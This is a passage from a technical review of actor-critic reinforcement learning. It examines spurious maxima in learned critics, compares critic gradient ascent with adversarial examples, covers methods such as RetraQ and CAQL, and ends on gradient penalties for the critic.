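The error can grow with each update. Yue and colleagues call this *self-excitation*, and it requires both bootstrapping and a kernel that is larger at a distance. Suppose the estimate for a recorded action is 6.0, its target is 6.9, and an update raises the estimate by 0.1. If the actor's next action is at the border, where the output moves 4.5 times as much, the estimate there rises by 0.45. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target rises by 0.9 × 0.45 ≈ 0.41. The estimate is now 6.1 and the target 7.31, so the difference has grown from 0.9 to 1.21. The next update is therefore larger, and the rising estimate at the border keeps the actor there.

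For a whole dataset, Yue and colleagues collect the kernel values in a matrix,

A = γG(X\*,X) − G(X,X)

where X stands for the recorded states and actions, X\* for the next states with the actions that maximise the critic, and G for the table of k between two such sets. Training diverges if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. The largest eigenvalue was positive in the runs whose estimates later exceeded a million. In one run, a line fitted to steps 450 to 500 predicted a collapse at step 605, and the network's output did become undefined at that step.

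These predictions hold for a simplified version of training, with no slow target copies and no constraint that keeps the actor near the data. They also assume the actor's actions have stopped changing, and Yue and colleagues say their analysis does not extend to online learning, where new data keep altering the kernel. But the link to sparse data also appeared in complete algorithms. When Yue and colleagues kept only 1% of the transitions in D4RL's locomotion datasets, the value estimates diverged in every offline method they tried, including methods that constrain the actor.

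### More action dimensions and sequences of actions

Each additional torque adds a direction in which the critic's slope may be wrong. The paper on infeasible actions argues that extrapolation gets worse with more dimensions, because an estimate that rises past the data along just one of them can lead to an unintended action being selected. If each torque independently had a 10% chance of such a rise, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52% with seven torques, and about 97% with the 35 torques of an actor that outputs five time steps at once. In practice the chances may not be independent, since the torques share the network's weights. A single narrow bump has less effect as dimensions are added, because it captures a smaller share of starting actions.

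Measurements from 2026 agree with the argument but don't isolate the number of dimensions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) scored the reliability of the critic's action gradient at 0.82 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 6 action dimensions, and 0.58 on Ant, a four-legged one with 8. The paper suggests that the extra dimensions may explain the difference, but the two robots differ in many other ways. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) added joints to Ant, giving it 12 action dimensions, and to Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, giving it 14. A standard learner got low returns on both, but this result doesn't describe the critic's landscape, and additional joints also make a robot harder to control.

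*Action chunking*, or outputting several actions at once, increases the number of action dimensions without changing the robot. In *Coarse-to-fine Q-Network with Action Sequence for Data-Efficient Robot Learning*, Seo and Abbeel (2024) gave SAC (the soft actor-critic described earlier) and TD3 an actor that outputs a sequence of actions and a critic that evaluates the sequence. Both algorithms severely overestimated values and failed on a task in which a simulated humanoid has to stand. Seo and Abbeel attribute this to the larger action space, which makes the critic more prone to error, and to the actor exploiting that error. Their own method has no actor. It divides each action's range into a few bins, picks the bin with the highest estimate and divides that bin again. This method avoided the overestimation, but it also replaces continuous ascent with a choice among bins, so the comparison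 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the actor.

Sequences did make values easier to fit on recorded behaviour. Seo and Abbeel trained networks to predict the return directly from human demonstrations, with no bootstrapping and no actor, and networks given 50 actions made smaller errors on held-out data than networks given a single action. But the same kind of input did harm when an actor could search over it.

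*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) describes a further benefit. A critic that takes in h actions can use a target that adds the h rewards they earned to its estimate for the state h steps later, so its own estimate enters the target only once every h steps. With γ = 0.99, a leftover error of 0.1 per update adds up to 10 with one-step targets, but to 0.1/(1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 2 with h = 5, if the leftover error stays the same size. It may be larger, because a critic over 35 torques can be wrong in many more directions than a critic over seven. The method therefore adds a constraint that keeps the chosen sequences close to the recorded ones. The standard forms of SAC and TD3 have no such constraint.

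## Is following a critic's gradient like building an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network gives the wrong output. In the best-known cases, a change too small for a person to notice makes a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Attackers find the change by following a gradient with respect to the network's input, and an actor similarly learns from the critic's gradient with respect to the action. The resemblance is close for a single step, but much weaker for a whole training run.

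### The fast gradient sign method

Take a network that is simply linear, g(x) = w·x, where x is a list of pixel values, and suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The output rises most if ε is added to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracted from every pixel with a negative one. That change is ε sign(w), and it raises the output by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. The fast gradient sign method treats a real classifier as linear near the image and applies the same rule:

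x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ,x,y))

Here J is the classifier's loss, y is the correct label and θ is the weights, which stay fixed. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that this crude approximation still fools many classifiers because deep networks often learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces.

The method relies on many tiny changes adding up. Huang and colleagues attacked policies that play Atari games from four grey images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. If the weights of a linear network had an average size of 0.1, an ε of 0.001 would move its output by 28,224 × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 2.8. A change of 0.001 disappears when the image is rounded to 256 levels of brightness, yet in many of their experiments a change that small cut the policy's score by half or more.

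### The same step on an action

One step of gradient ascent on the critic is

a⁺ = a + η ∇aQ(s,a)

Both formulas hold the weights fixed, differentiate with respect to the input and move the input uphill. The sign function is a minor difference, because Huang and colleagues also used a version that limits the Euclidean length of the change and moves along the gradient itself.

A more important difference is that the attacker's J measures error, so any increase in it is harmful. The critic's Q is an estimate of value, and raising it is harmful only where the true value doesn't also rise. In the earlier example of a narrow bump at torque 0.6, lowering the torque from 0.9 to 0.899 raises both the estimate and the true value by 0.0018. At torque 0.58, on the side of the bump, raising the torque by 0.001 raises the estimate by 0.014 but lowers the true value by about 0.001, so only this second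 step resembles an attack.

Attacks on a policy's observations also leave the correct answer unchanged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines its setting so that the policy acts on an altered observation while the environment continues from the true state. But if an actor changes a torque, the arm moves differently, so the true value changes too.

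### Who makes the comparison, and on what evidence

Zhao and colleagues write in *SPAR* that ascent on the critic "essentially degenerates into generating adversarial examples for the critic". They cite *S4RL* (Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg, 2021), which is weak support for a claim about actions because it changes recorded states. *S4RL* makes small changes to these states, including adversarial changes with ε = 0.0001, to help offline critics generalise.

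The comparison also appears in work on learned objectives in general. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) uses a fixed set of inputs and their measured scores to look for an input that scores higher, a problem with no states or time steps. The method runs several steps of gradient ascent on the learned model from inputs in the dataset, then trains the model to give lower values to the resulting inputs, which the paper calls adversarial. A weight α sets the strength of this correction. If α is too small, the model may still overestimate, and if it is too large, the optimiser can't leave the dataset. The method assumes that ascent tends to find overrated inputs, which is plausible but not a finding of the paper.

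Zhao and colleagues' experiments measure only how far critic gradients push actions away from the data. Their method clones a policy from the data, freezes it and learns small corrections to its actions. A generative model proposes corrections like those in the data, the critic scores them, and the policy moves towards their average, weighted by the scores, without using the critic's gradient. They prove that if two points lie a distance ℓ apart on a surface with curvature at most κ, the straight line between them is never more than κℓ²/8 from the surface. With κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, the bound is 0.00125, while a gradient step of length 0.1 at 30 degrees to the surface ends about 0.05 away from it.

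A variant of this sampling method climbs the critic's gradient through the generative model instead. On a dataset of a robot hand turning a pen, the gradient variant's outlying actions were 6.32 times as far from the nearest recorded actions as the dataset's own boundary, against 0.98 times for the sampling method. With the same weight on the critic, the gradient variant scored 74.1 and the sampling method 76.2, a difference smaller than the sampling method's standard deviation of 3.5 over three seeds. In a large maze, the gradient variant scored only 21.6 against 71.0. On one Hopper dataset, however, adding direct gradient ascent to a simpler version of the policy raised its score from 72.7 to 101.9. So the gradient does take actions off the data, but that is not always harmful.

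### Distance, dimensions and shared weights

An adversarial image has to stay close to a natural one, or people would notice the change, but an actor's action has no such limit. In many small steps, it can move across the whole range of torques and end up at a false maximum far from where it started. Many offline methods add a penalty for leaving the recorded actions, which acts roughly like the bound ε on an adversarial image.

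A small perturbation also has less effect when the action is only seven torques for an arm. With the slopes and the ε from the Atari example, changing all seven would raise a linear critic's estimate by only 7 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0007. A small change in a few torques can raise the estimate much only if the critic is steep, so a false peak has to be both narrow and high. A robot policy that outputs 30 time steps of 16 commands has 480 numbers to change, and the same calculation gives 0.048. The comparison with images therefore fits better as action sequences get longer.

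An attacker can tailor a perturbation to each image, while an actor has to serve all states with one set of weights, so it is more like one small network that alters every image. Suppose a batch has 100 states, and in four of them the actor's action sits on the side of a narrow bump with a slope of 15 in a random direction. If the states share weights fully, those slopes contribute about 15 × √4 / 100 = 0.3 to the average gradient. A false slope of 1 that points the same way in every state contributes 1. Shared weights therefore protect the actor somewhat from peaks that differ between states, but not from errors that recur across states, such as a critic's tendency to rise towards full torque. Methods that climb the critic separately in each state, while the robot is running, lack this protection and are more like adversarial attacks.

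### Do separately trained critics share spurious maxima?

Adversarial inputs often work on more than one network. Huang and colleagues built perturbations using one policy and tested them on another trained from a different random starting point. The perturbations lowered the second policy's score, though less than perturbations built for it directly. For most games, perturbations also transferred between policies trained with different algorithms.

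If critics share false maxima in the same way, training several and trusting the lowest estimate won't help much. For the critics u + 0.75v and u − 0.75v from the previous section, the lower estimate is u − 0.75|v|. For any u, this is highest on the data, where v = 0, so the false slope disappears. If both critics had learned u + 0.75v, the lower estimate would still have the false slope.

The same reasoning applies to penalties based on disagreement. Suppose all the critics agree at a recorded action. At a small distance k from it in some direction, the standard deviation of their estimates is about k times the standard deviation of their slopes in that direction. If their action gradients are aligned, this standard deviation and the penalty are both close to zero, even if every critic is wrong. An, Moon and colleagues therefore add a loss term that makes the critics' action gradients at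 recorded actions less alike (*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, 2021).

Independent critics can agree by chance too. Suppose the data leave d directions unexplored and each of N critics has an independent random slope in those directions, as likely to point one way as the opposite way. By Wendel's theorem, the probability that some direction exists in which all N critics rise is

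P = 2^−(N−1) × Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

For seven torques recorded along a single curve, d is 6. With two critics P is 1, so there is always a direction in which both rise. With ten critics P is still about 75%, and with fifty it is less than one in a hundred million. For a sequence of 35 torques, d is 34, and P is about 99% even with fifty critics. The lowest estimate rises more slowly than a typical single critic, but gradient ascent can still follow it. Real critics usually learn from the same data, and often from the same targets, so their errors probably agree more often than in this calculation.

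The evidence is mixed on whether different critics overrate the same actions. Zhao and colleagues score actions by the mean of several critics minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Removing the standard deviation lowered the score from 76.2 to 39.2 on the pen task and from 101.9 to 55.2 on Hopper, which suggests that the critics disagreed at many of the overrated actions. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, however, the method that reached the highest estimates performed poorly. It was climbing the lower of two critics, so both must have overrated its actions. But climbing the lower estimate directly favours actions where the two happen to agree. An experiment closer to the Atari one would be to climb one critic alone and then check whether another also gives the resulting action a high value.

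### Gradients at half-finished actions

That failure arose at actions absent from the critic's training data. The policies in these experiments use *flow matching*. They start from random noise and turn it into an action in small steps, each following a velocity v that a network outputs. Critics train only on finished actions, so the half-finished ones are also outside their training data.

QFQL, the method that failed, adds the critic's gradient at each half-finished action to the velocity. False peaks may not explain all of its poor results. In a one-dimensional illustration, the value function is exact and has a single peak at the best action, yet the gradient at half-finished actions leads the policy to the wrong action at every strength tested. This happens because the gradient is based on the value of the half-finished action, not the value of the action it will become.

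Q-Guided Flow, the method the same work proposes, first estimates the finished action in one jump, â = aₜ + (1 − t) v(s,aₜ,t), where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action. It then adds the critic's gradient at â to the velocity. It clearly outperformed both QFQL and a critic trained on noisy actions, an idea borrowed from classifiers trained to resist perturbations. But QFQL did better on the easiest of five harder environments, where the policy has to reach a specified goal, so gradients at unfamiliar actions are unreliable but not always wrong.

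### Pulling the action back towards the data

Liu and colleagues designed RetraQ to remove the part of the critic's gradient that the data leave undetermined. They also start from a flow-matching policy, trained to imitate the recorded actions and then frozen. At t = 0.9, a flow policy can estimate which clean action lies behind a slightly noisy one:

R(s,a) = t·a + (1 − t) v(s, t·a, t)

RetraQ makes three calculations:

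1. Compute the critic's gradient, g = ∇aQ(s,a).
2. Filter it by multiplying by the Jacobian of R, the matrix of derivatives of R's output with respect to the action: g̃ = J·g.
3. Take a step and pull the result back towards the data: a⁺ = R(s, a + η g̃).

The filter works because a perfectly trained R barely responds to changes that are rare in the recorded actions. Setting t = 0.9 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation σ of about 0.11. If the recorded actions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ along some direction, the filter multiplies the gradient in that direction by τ²/(τ² + σ²). For example, if the operator varied u with a standard deviation of 0.5 and v with a standard deviation of 0.02, the filter keeps about 95% of the slope in u and about 3% of the slope in v.

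The difference builds up over repeated steps. For example, suppose the critic is u + 0.75v, the true value is u − v², and η = 0.2. Starting from (0, 0), five plain steps reach (1.0, 0.75), where the estimate is 1.56 and the true value is 0.44. Five RetraQ steps reach about (0.83, 0.0002), where the estimate and the true value are both about 0.83. The pull-back also slows progress in u a little, because it draws actions towards the middle of the data.

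The third calculation is needed because data often lie on a curved surface, and a step in the right direction can still leave that surface. For example, a step of 0.2 along the tangent of a circle of radius 1 ends about 0.02 outside the circle.

Liu and colleagues tested these parts on a 16-dimensional problem with a known surface and a known true objective. They ran 30 rounds of refining actions and retraining the policy on them, with eight random seeds. The table gives medians over the seeds.

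| Update | Critic's estimate | True objective | Distance from surface (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 1.50 | −16.8 | 1.016 |
| Filter only | 0.68 | −0.58 | 0.430 |
| Pull-back only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.073 |
| Filter and pull-back (RetraQ) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.028 |

The imitating policy started at a true objective of 0.39. Plain ascent produced the highest estimate and by far the worst result, while both versions with the pull-back kept the estimate within 0.07 of the true value. The researchers wrote the critic as a formula instead of training it, so the experiment shows what repeated ascent does on a misleading critic, but not how misleading trained critics are.

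### Results on simulated and real robots

Liu and colleagues ran a test with trained critics on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They trained three actors per method, each starting from the imitating policy and then learning online, and ran each actor for 30 episodes per task. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations across the three actors.

| Method | Spatial (6 tasks) | Goal (10 tasks) | Object (10 tasks) |
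|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.3 | 69.0 | 55.3 |
| Plain ascent | 59.3 ± 7.3 | 67.9 ± 5.8 | 56.6 ± 6.4 |
| Filter only | 63.5 ± 10.1 | 70.9 ± 5.6 | 57.8 ± 6.0 |
| Pull-back only | 75.4 ± 1.7 | 79.4 ± 1.4 | 62.1 ± 6.7 |
| RetraQ | 78.1 ± 4.2 | 81.3 ± 3.7 | 66.4 ± 5.2 |

The pull-back accounts for most of the gain. The filter adds 1.9 to 4.3 points on top of it, which is within the variation between the three actors. On another simulated task, moving a single cube, plain ascent reached 97.0% and RetraQ 98.75%, with two actors each. The filtered gradient there pointed almost exactly the same way as the original, so the filter had little to correct.

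In a real-world test in which a robot had to plug in a phone charger, the imitating policy succeeded in 55% of 60 trials. Without retraining the policy, RetraQ raised this to 76.7% with a linear critic (p = 0.02) and 73.3% with a nonlinear one (p = 0.06). The best competing method reached 63.3% and 66.7% with these critics, and RetraQ's lead over it was not statistically significant. The pull-back without the filter reached 73.3% and 66.7%, so the filter added two successes in 60 trials with the linear critic and four with the nonlinear one. With online training, RetraQ reached 98.3% after half an hour and 100% after an hour, averaged over three training runs of 60 trials each. The best competing methods reached 95.0% and 93.3% at those times.

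One of the rivals, Q-VGM, failed in all 60 trials with the linear critic. It takes several ascent steps and keeps the action with the highest estimate. A linear critic has no peak, so the farthest action always has the highest estimate. With the nonlinear critic, trained on the same 270 trials, Q-VGM succeeded 58.3% of the time. At least in this case, the harmful direction didn't carry over from one critic to the other.

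RetraQ's filter depends on how well the flow policy has learned the shape of the data. In a separate test with a fixed amount of training, the filter removed most of the undetermined slope at 8 dimensions but almost none at 512. The flow policy also fit worse in higher dimensions, so the test can't separate the effect of dimension from that of poor fit. In Q-Guided Flow, by contrast, dropping the flow's Jacobian from the gradient improved results. The two findings may be compatible, because Q-Guided Flow would use the Jacobian at every stage, starting from pure noise, where the one-jump estimate can be crude, while RetraQ uses it only near finished actions.

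### What feedback changes

A trained classifier doesn't learn the correct label when it is attacked. Online learning is closer to *adversarial training*, in which a classifier learns from adversarial images with their correct labels, because the real reward corrects the critic when it overrates an action. Offline learning lacks this correction.

Liu and colleagues ran the online and offline settings on the same ten LIBERO Goal tasks. In the offline version, they repeatedly refined the policy's actions against a fixed critic and retrained the policy on the results. After three rounds, plain ascent fell to 23.3%, compared with 67.9% online. RetraQ fell to 50.0%, compared with 81.3% online and 69.0% for imitation alone. The settings also differed in how the critics were trained and how many updates the actors received, so missing feedback may not explain the whole gap.

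Advantage-weighted regression improved to 76.1% over the same three offline rounds. It imitates recorded actions in proportion to how good the critic rates them and never uses the critic's gradient. RetraQ was still at 67.8% after the first round, so its losses came from repeating the rounds. Liu and colleagues can't tell from the final scores whether the refined actions were wrong or the policy failed to learn them accurately.

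## How common are spurious maxima in trained critics?

Nobody seems to have measured how common spurious maxima are. A short search of preprints found no study that reports the share of states, tasks or algorithms in which a trained critic has one. Researchers have instead plotted a few critics, searched for actions that a critic rates above the actor's, and compared critics' estimates with real returns. This work shows that some critics have several maxima and that actors can miss the highest one, but on benchmark tasks it doesn't show which maxima are spurious.

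### Plots of the critic over the action

If the action is a single number, plotting the critic's value against the action shows every maximum in a given state. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Zeroth-Order Supervised Policy Improvement*, plotted such curves for TD3 on Pendulum-v0, a task in which a weak motor has to swing a hanging pole upright. They describe the learned critics as "always non-convex" and conclude that in many states TD3 can't find the best action. They don't say how many states they examined or how many maxima the curves had.

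In 2024, Jain and colleagues found that the ordinary inverted pendulum has the smooth, simple landscape described earlier. When they made parts of the action range invalid, the landscape had many local maxima. For one state of this restricted task, TD3's actor had stopped at a local maximum well below the highest one in the final critic.

The plots for the two ordinary tasks can both be right, partly because the tasks differ more than their names suggest. In one, a pole that hangs still can swing up to either side, so full torque in either direction is about equally good, while zero torque wastes a time step. The true value therefore has two maxima in that state, and so would a perfect critic's estimate. In the other, the cart has only one sensible response when the pole leans to the right.

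The choice of state matters for the same reason. Once the hanging pole is moving, one direction is usually better, so the same critic can have two maxima in one state and a single maximum in another.

Sun and colleagues also plotted their critics during training, when the data are still sparse and the targets keep changing, so some false peaks may disappear later. *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* traced much of the error in its one-step task to selecting overestimated actions. Training was faster when the agent collected data near its current policy, because it then tried these actions more often.

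Calling a critic's landscape "non-convex" also doesn't show that it has more than one maximum. Because the actor maximises the critic, the convenient property is concavity, which means that the curve bends downwards everywhere. A bell curve is neither convex nor concave, since it bends downwards near its peak and upwards in its tails, yet it has a single maximum that ascent can reach from any starting point.

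### Real peaks from a restricted action range

The many maxima in the restricted pendulum task may be real, because the restriction changes the true value. When the actor chooses an invalid action, the simulator replaces it with −1, which pushes the cart to the left, so all invalid actions have the same true value as −1.

For example, suppose the true value without the restriction is 1 − a², and the only valid actions lie between −0.7 and −0.4, between −0.1 and 0.2, and between 0.5 and 0.8. Every other action is worth 1 − (−1)² = 0. The true value then has three peaks, at −0.4 (worth 0.84), 0 (worth 1) and 0.5 (worth 0.75). A critic with these three peaks would have no spurious maximum, but gradient ascent from 0.7 would still end at 0.5 and earn 0.75 instead of 1.

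Jain and colleagues attribute the rough landscapes to the tasks, not to errors in the critic. But their plots show only the critic's values, so a false peak would look the same as a real one.

### Plots with more than one torque

Hopper has three torques, so a complete plot would need four dimensions. Jain and colleagues sampled 10,000 actions and flattened them into two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. On the ordinary Hopper task, the critic had a large region of high values with a clear path leading up to it. On a restricted version, it appeared to have more local maxima. Jain and colleagues warn that UMAP distorts distances and that their plotting method can add roughness. They draw no firm conclusions about Walker2d, with six torques, or Ant, with eight, because flattening those spaces to two dimensions loses too much information.

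A slice along one torque can also show a peak where the full landscape has none. In the critic Q = −a² − b² + 3ab, where a and b are torques, the slice over a with b = 0 has its maximum at a = 0, and the same holds for the slice over b with a = 0. But along a = b, Q = a², which increases away from (0, 0), so that point is not a maximum.

Both *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* and Jain and colleagues argue that local maxima are a bigger problem over actions than over a network's weights, because actions have far fewer dimensions. A rough calculation supports this. A point with zero slope is a maximum only if the landscape bends downwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to bend up or down, 1 in 8 such points would be a maximum with three torques, and 1 in 131,072 with the 17 torques of Humanoid, a simulated human figure. This doesn't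 show how common maxima are, since the number of points with zero slope may also grow with the dimension. It also ignores maxima at the limits of the action range, where the slope need not be zero.

### Exact maximization of the critic

A search for better actions under the same critic measures how much the actor misses. For a small critic built from rectified linear units, the search can even be exact. Ryu, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *CAQL*, turn it into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a unit receives the input x and outputs z = max(0, x), and x always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Four conditions then describe the unit exactly:

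z ≥ x, z ≥ 0, z ≤ x − L(1 − ζ), z ≤ Uζ

The conditions force z = x if ζ = 1 and z = 0 if ζ = 0. Once every ζ is fixed, the critic is linear in the action and its maximum is easy to compute. The critics in the main experiments had 32 + 16 = 48 units, so there are 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) combinations of ζ values. A solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but a typical search still took about 84 milliseconds on Hopper, roughly 900 times as long as gradient ascent. Jain and colleagues used critics with 512 units, for which an exact search could be far slower.

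Ryu and colleagues compared exact search with gradient ascent and with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of actions, fits a bell curve to those with the highest estimates, draws the next batch from that curve and repeats. Each version of the algorithm used the value its search found for the next state in the critic's target. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over ten random seeds, with the best settings for each version. Episodes lasted 200 steps.

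| Task (torque limit) | Torques | Exact search | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (±2) | 1 | −143 ± 161 | −146 ± 136 | −145 ± 209 |
| Hopper (±1) | 3 | 460 ± 145 | 428 ± 151 | 417 ± 145 |
| HalfCheetah (±0.5) | 6 | 719 ± 200 | 736 ± 123 | 687 ± 224 |
| Ant (±0.25) | 8 | 413 ± 60 | 443 ± 66 | 451 ± 55 |
| Humanoid (±0.25) | 17 | 460 ± 143 | 623 ± 158 | 530 ± 180 |

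On Pendulum, the task that Sun and colleagues plotted, all three versions did as well as TD3, which had a return of −142. If the critic has several maxima there, they did little harm to the actor's return by the end of training. This fits the explanation that two of the maxima are about equally good.

On Hopper, exact search led by only about half a standard error, which could easily be chance. Its lead was larger across all 32 combinations of settings that Ryu and colleagues tried, where it averaged 352, against 252 for gradient ascent and 242 for the cross-entropy method.

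Exact search did worse than gradient ascent on Humanoid, by about 2.4 standard errors. Ryu and colleagues speculate that the small critic couldn't represent the true values of such a complex task, so maximising it exactly did harm. This is plausible, because exact search can find a false peak anywhere in the action range and put it into the target at once. With a torque limit of ±0.1, which leaves less room for false peaks, the three versions finished close together. But they didn't check the critic's estimates at the chosen actions against real returns, so they can't confirm the explanation.

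They also varied the length of the gradient search. On Hopper, the return was 371 with up to 200 ascent steps per search and 360 with a single step. It was 460 with a rule that stopped the search earlier when the critic's error was large, which used about 60 steps on average. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations, but they don't suggest that a longer search is always better.

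These numbers don't measure the suboptimality gap, because each version trained its own critic and a difference in return reflects the quality of both the search and the critic. Even in the exact version, the agents acted through a separate actor network fitted to the search results. Measuring the gap would require running the exact search on a single trained critic in many states and subtracting the critic's value at the actor's action from the maximum. Ryu and colleagues had the tools for this but published only returns and solver times.

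### Other searches and missed maxima

Sun and colleagues replaced most of TD3's gradient ascent with a search over 50 sampled actions, some from the whole range and some near the actor's current output. The actor learns to imitate the action with the highest estimate, and a second, smaller network adds a fine correction by gradient ascent. After a million steps, this method beat TD3 by 15% on Hopper, 7% on HalfCheetah, 5% on Walker2d, 3% on Ant and 1% on Humanoid. When they sampled only near the actor's output, it performed about as well as TD3, which suggests that TD3 was missing better actions farther away. If the distant high estimates had mostly been false, the wider search should have lowered returns.

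The evidence is weaker in high dimensions. Fifty random actions cover a single torque range densely, but with d torques the typical distance from the best action to the nearest sample shrinks only as 50^(−1/d). For Humanoid that factor is 0.79, so the search leaves most of the space unexplored and could easily have missed both real and false peaks. Jain and colleagues, who used several actors instead of random samples, saw no gain on ordinary Hopper and Walker2d.

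Jain and colleagues also trained an agent with three actors, then removed two and kept the critic fixed. The remaining actor earned much less, so it was missing better actions under the same critic. They report the difference in returns, not in the critic's values.

An actor can also miss a maximum when the critic is accurate. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) tested a one-step task with two torques and two reward peaks, where the reward is the true value. The deterministic policy gradient consistently led to the lower peak under three ways of exploring, although the learned critic was accurate enough. *Actor-Expert* (Lim, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) showed that critics restricted to simple shapes fail on a toy task whose true values also have two peaks. The researchers built both tasks to have two peaks, so the results don't indicate how common such landscapes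 are.

A count of missed maxima would include all of these cases, so it can't serve as a count of spurious ones. It would include an actor stuck on a real but lower peak, where the critic is correct, and an actor that stays at the true optimum while the critic's highest point is a false peak. Some papers, such as *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, cite earlier work for the claim that actors get stuck, and these citations add no evidence.

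### Comparisons with real returns

In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues measured an exploitation gap by comparing DDPG's value estimates with the returns its actor earned. A gap at the actor's action doesn't show that the critic has a spurious peak there. If the true value is 1 − a² and the critic's estimate is 1.5 − a², the gap is 0.5 at every torque, the same as at the top of the narrow bump. But the critic's only maximum is at the correct action, a = 0, where the actor earns 1.

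Averages over many states also don't show how the error is spread across them. A mean gap of 0.05 could come from an error of 0.05 in every state, or from a false peak of height 0.5 in one state out of ten. Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel, so a mean gap of zero doesn't rule out false peaks.

Identifying a spurious maximum requires measuring how the critic's error changes from one action to the next, which takes the repeated simulator resets described earlier. The search found no study from 2023 to 2026 that makes this measurement on a benchmark task and compares the result with the critic's landscape. Liu and colleagues' controlled test of RetraQ comes closer, but the researchers wrote both the critic and the true objective themselves.

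*Model Based Meta Learning of Critics for Policy Gradients* (2022) gives a small example in which the true value has a known formula. The agent repeats the same action θ at every step, and the critic estimates a cost, so the actor looks for a minimum instead of a maximum. The fitted critic has its global minimum at the best action, θ = 3, and a second minimum at θ = 4 where the actor could get stuck. The true cost is a sum of squared distances to the goal, each a parabola in θ or a constant, so it has only one minimum and the one at θ = 4 is false. The example shows that fitting can create a false minimum, but it doesn't show that this happens often in large networks, because its critic has only one weight.

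### What a proper count would need

One useful measure of how common spurious maxima are is the share of states in which the critic has one anywhere in the action range. Another is the share in which the actor's action lies in the basin of one. The second measure matters more for the return and takes less computation, because it needs only one ascent per state, starting from the actor's action.

The states should come from the actor's episodes and, for offline methods, from the dataset as well. They should also come from several points in training, to show whether spurious maxima appear early and then vanish. States from one critic tend to resemble each other, so sampling more states per critic can't replace training more critics. Suppose a study takes 100 states from each of ten critics and finds spurious maxima in 20% of them. If all 1,000 states were independent, the standard error would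 be about 1.3 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1 between states of the same critic, the sample gives about as much information as 92 independent states, and the standard error rises to 4.2 points.

To find the maxima, the study would run gradient ascent from many starting actions and merge end points that lie close together. Smaller basins need more starts. If a basin covers 23% of the range, as the narrow bump's did, ten random starts miss it about 7% of the time. A basin that covers 1% needs about 300 starts to cut the chance of missing it to 5%. With seven torques, a basin that spans 23% of each range covers only 0.23⁷ ≈ 0.003% of the action space, so reaching the same 5% would take about 88,000 starts. The search should therefore also start from recorded actions and from the outputs of earlier versions of the actor, since these show where an actor is likely to go.

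The ascent must stay within the torque limits, and the count must include maxima at those limits. The count must also exclude bumps below a minimum height. The critic 1 − a² + 0.01 sin(100a) from earlier has about 16 local maxima, none of which rises more than about 0.02 above its surroundings. Without a minimum height, this critic would look far worse than the one with a single false bump of height 0.5. The study should therefore report how the count changes with the minimum height.

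For small critics, exact search can check whether the ascents missed the global maximum. For larger ones, Ryu and colleagues describe a calculation that needs less compute and gives an upper bound on the critic's highest value. Subtracting the critic's value at the actor's action from this bound gives an upper bound on the suboptimality gap, but it may be too loose to be useful. When they replaced exact search with this calculation in every target, the return on HalfCheetah fell from 849 to 407.

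Another check is to add artificial peaks of known height and width to a trained critic and see how many the search finds. If it finds 60% of them, a measured rate of 6% suggests a true rate of about 10%, provided natural peaks are about as easy to find as the artificial ones.

The next step is to run real episodes from each maximum and from its neighbours. On the narrow bump, actions of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 would earn about 0.70, 0.64 and 0.58. The true value rises as the action decreases across these actions, so the critic's maximum at 0.60 is spurious. With seven torques, there are 14 neighbouring actions, one step up and one step down in each torque, and the differences between their returns give the true slope. If that slope is clearly different from zero, the true value has no maximum there. A maximum at a torque limit needs a separate test of whether the true value also rises towards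 the limit.

These episodes have to match what the critic estimates. For TD3, they should follow the current actor after the first action and use the critic's discount factor. For SAC, they should also include the entropy bonus. With γ = 0.99, rewards after about 460 steps count for less than 1%, so an episode can stop there. Testing 1,000 states with three maxima each and 15 actions per maximum takes about 21 million simulator steps at one episode per action, or about twenty times as many as one of Sun and colleagues' million-step training runs. One episode per action is enough if the simulator and the actor are both deterministic. Otherwise, each action needs several.

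Finally, the study should record the width and curvature of every maximum, real or false. For critics made of flat facets, the measured curvature depends strongly on h, the distance over which it is measured. On the narrow bump, the curvature is about −990 when h is 0.02 but only about −100 when h is 0.1. A sensible choice of h is the size of the actor's exploration noise. One could use these measurements to test Zhao and colleagues' premise that false high values are usually sharp peaks.

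## What does a penalty on the critic's action gradient do?

In the worked example, the critic's slope reaches 16 on the narrow bump, while the true value is never steeper than 2. A *gradient penalty* uses this difference by adding a term to the critic's training loss that grows with the size of the action gradient. The trained critic is flatter but fits its targets slightly less closely.

### Two forms, and the cost of computing them

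The plain form charges for every slope:

λ · E[ ‖∇aQ(s,a)‖² ]

The threshold form charges only for the part of a slope above some limit K:

λ · E[ max(0, ‖∇aQ(s,a)‖ − K)² ]

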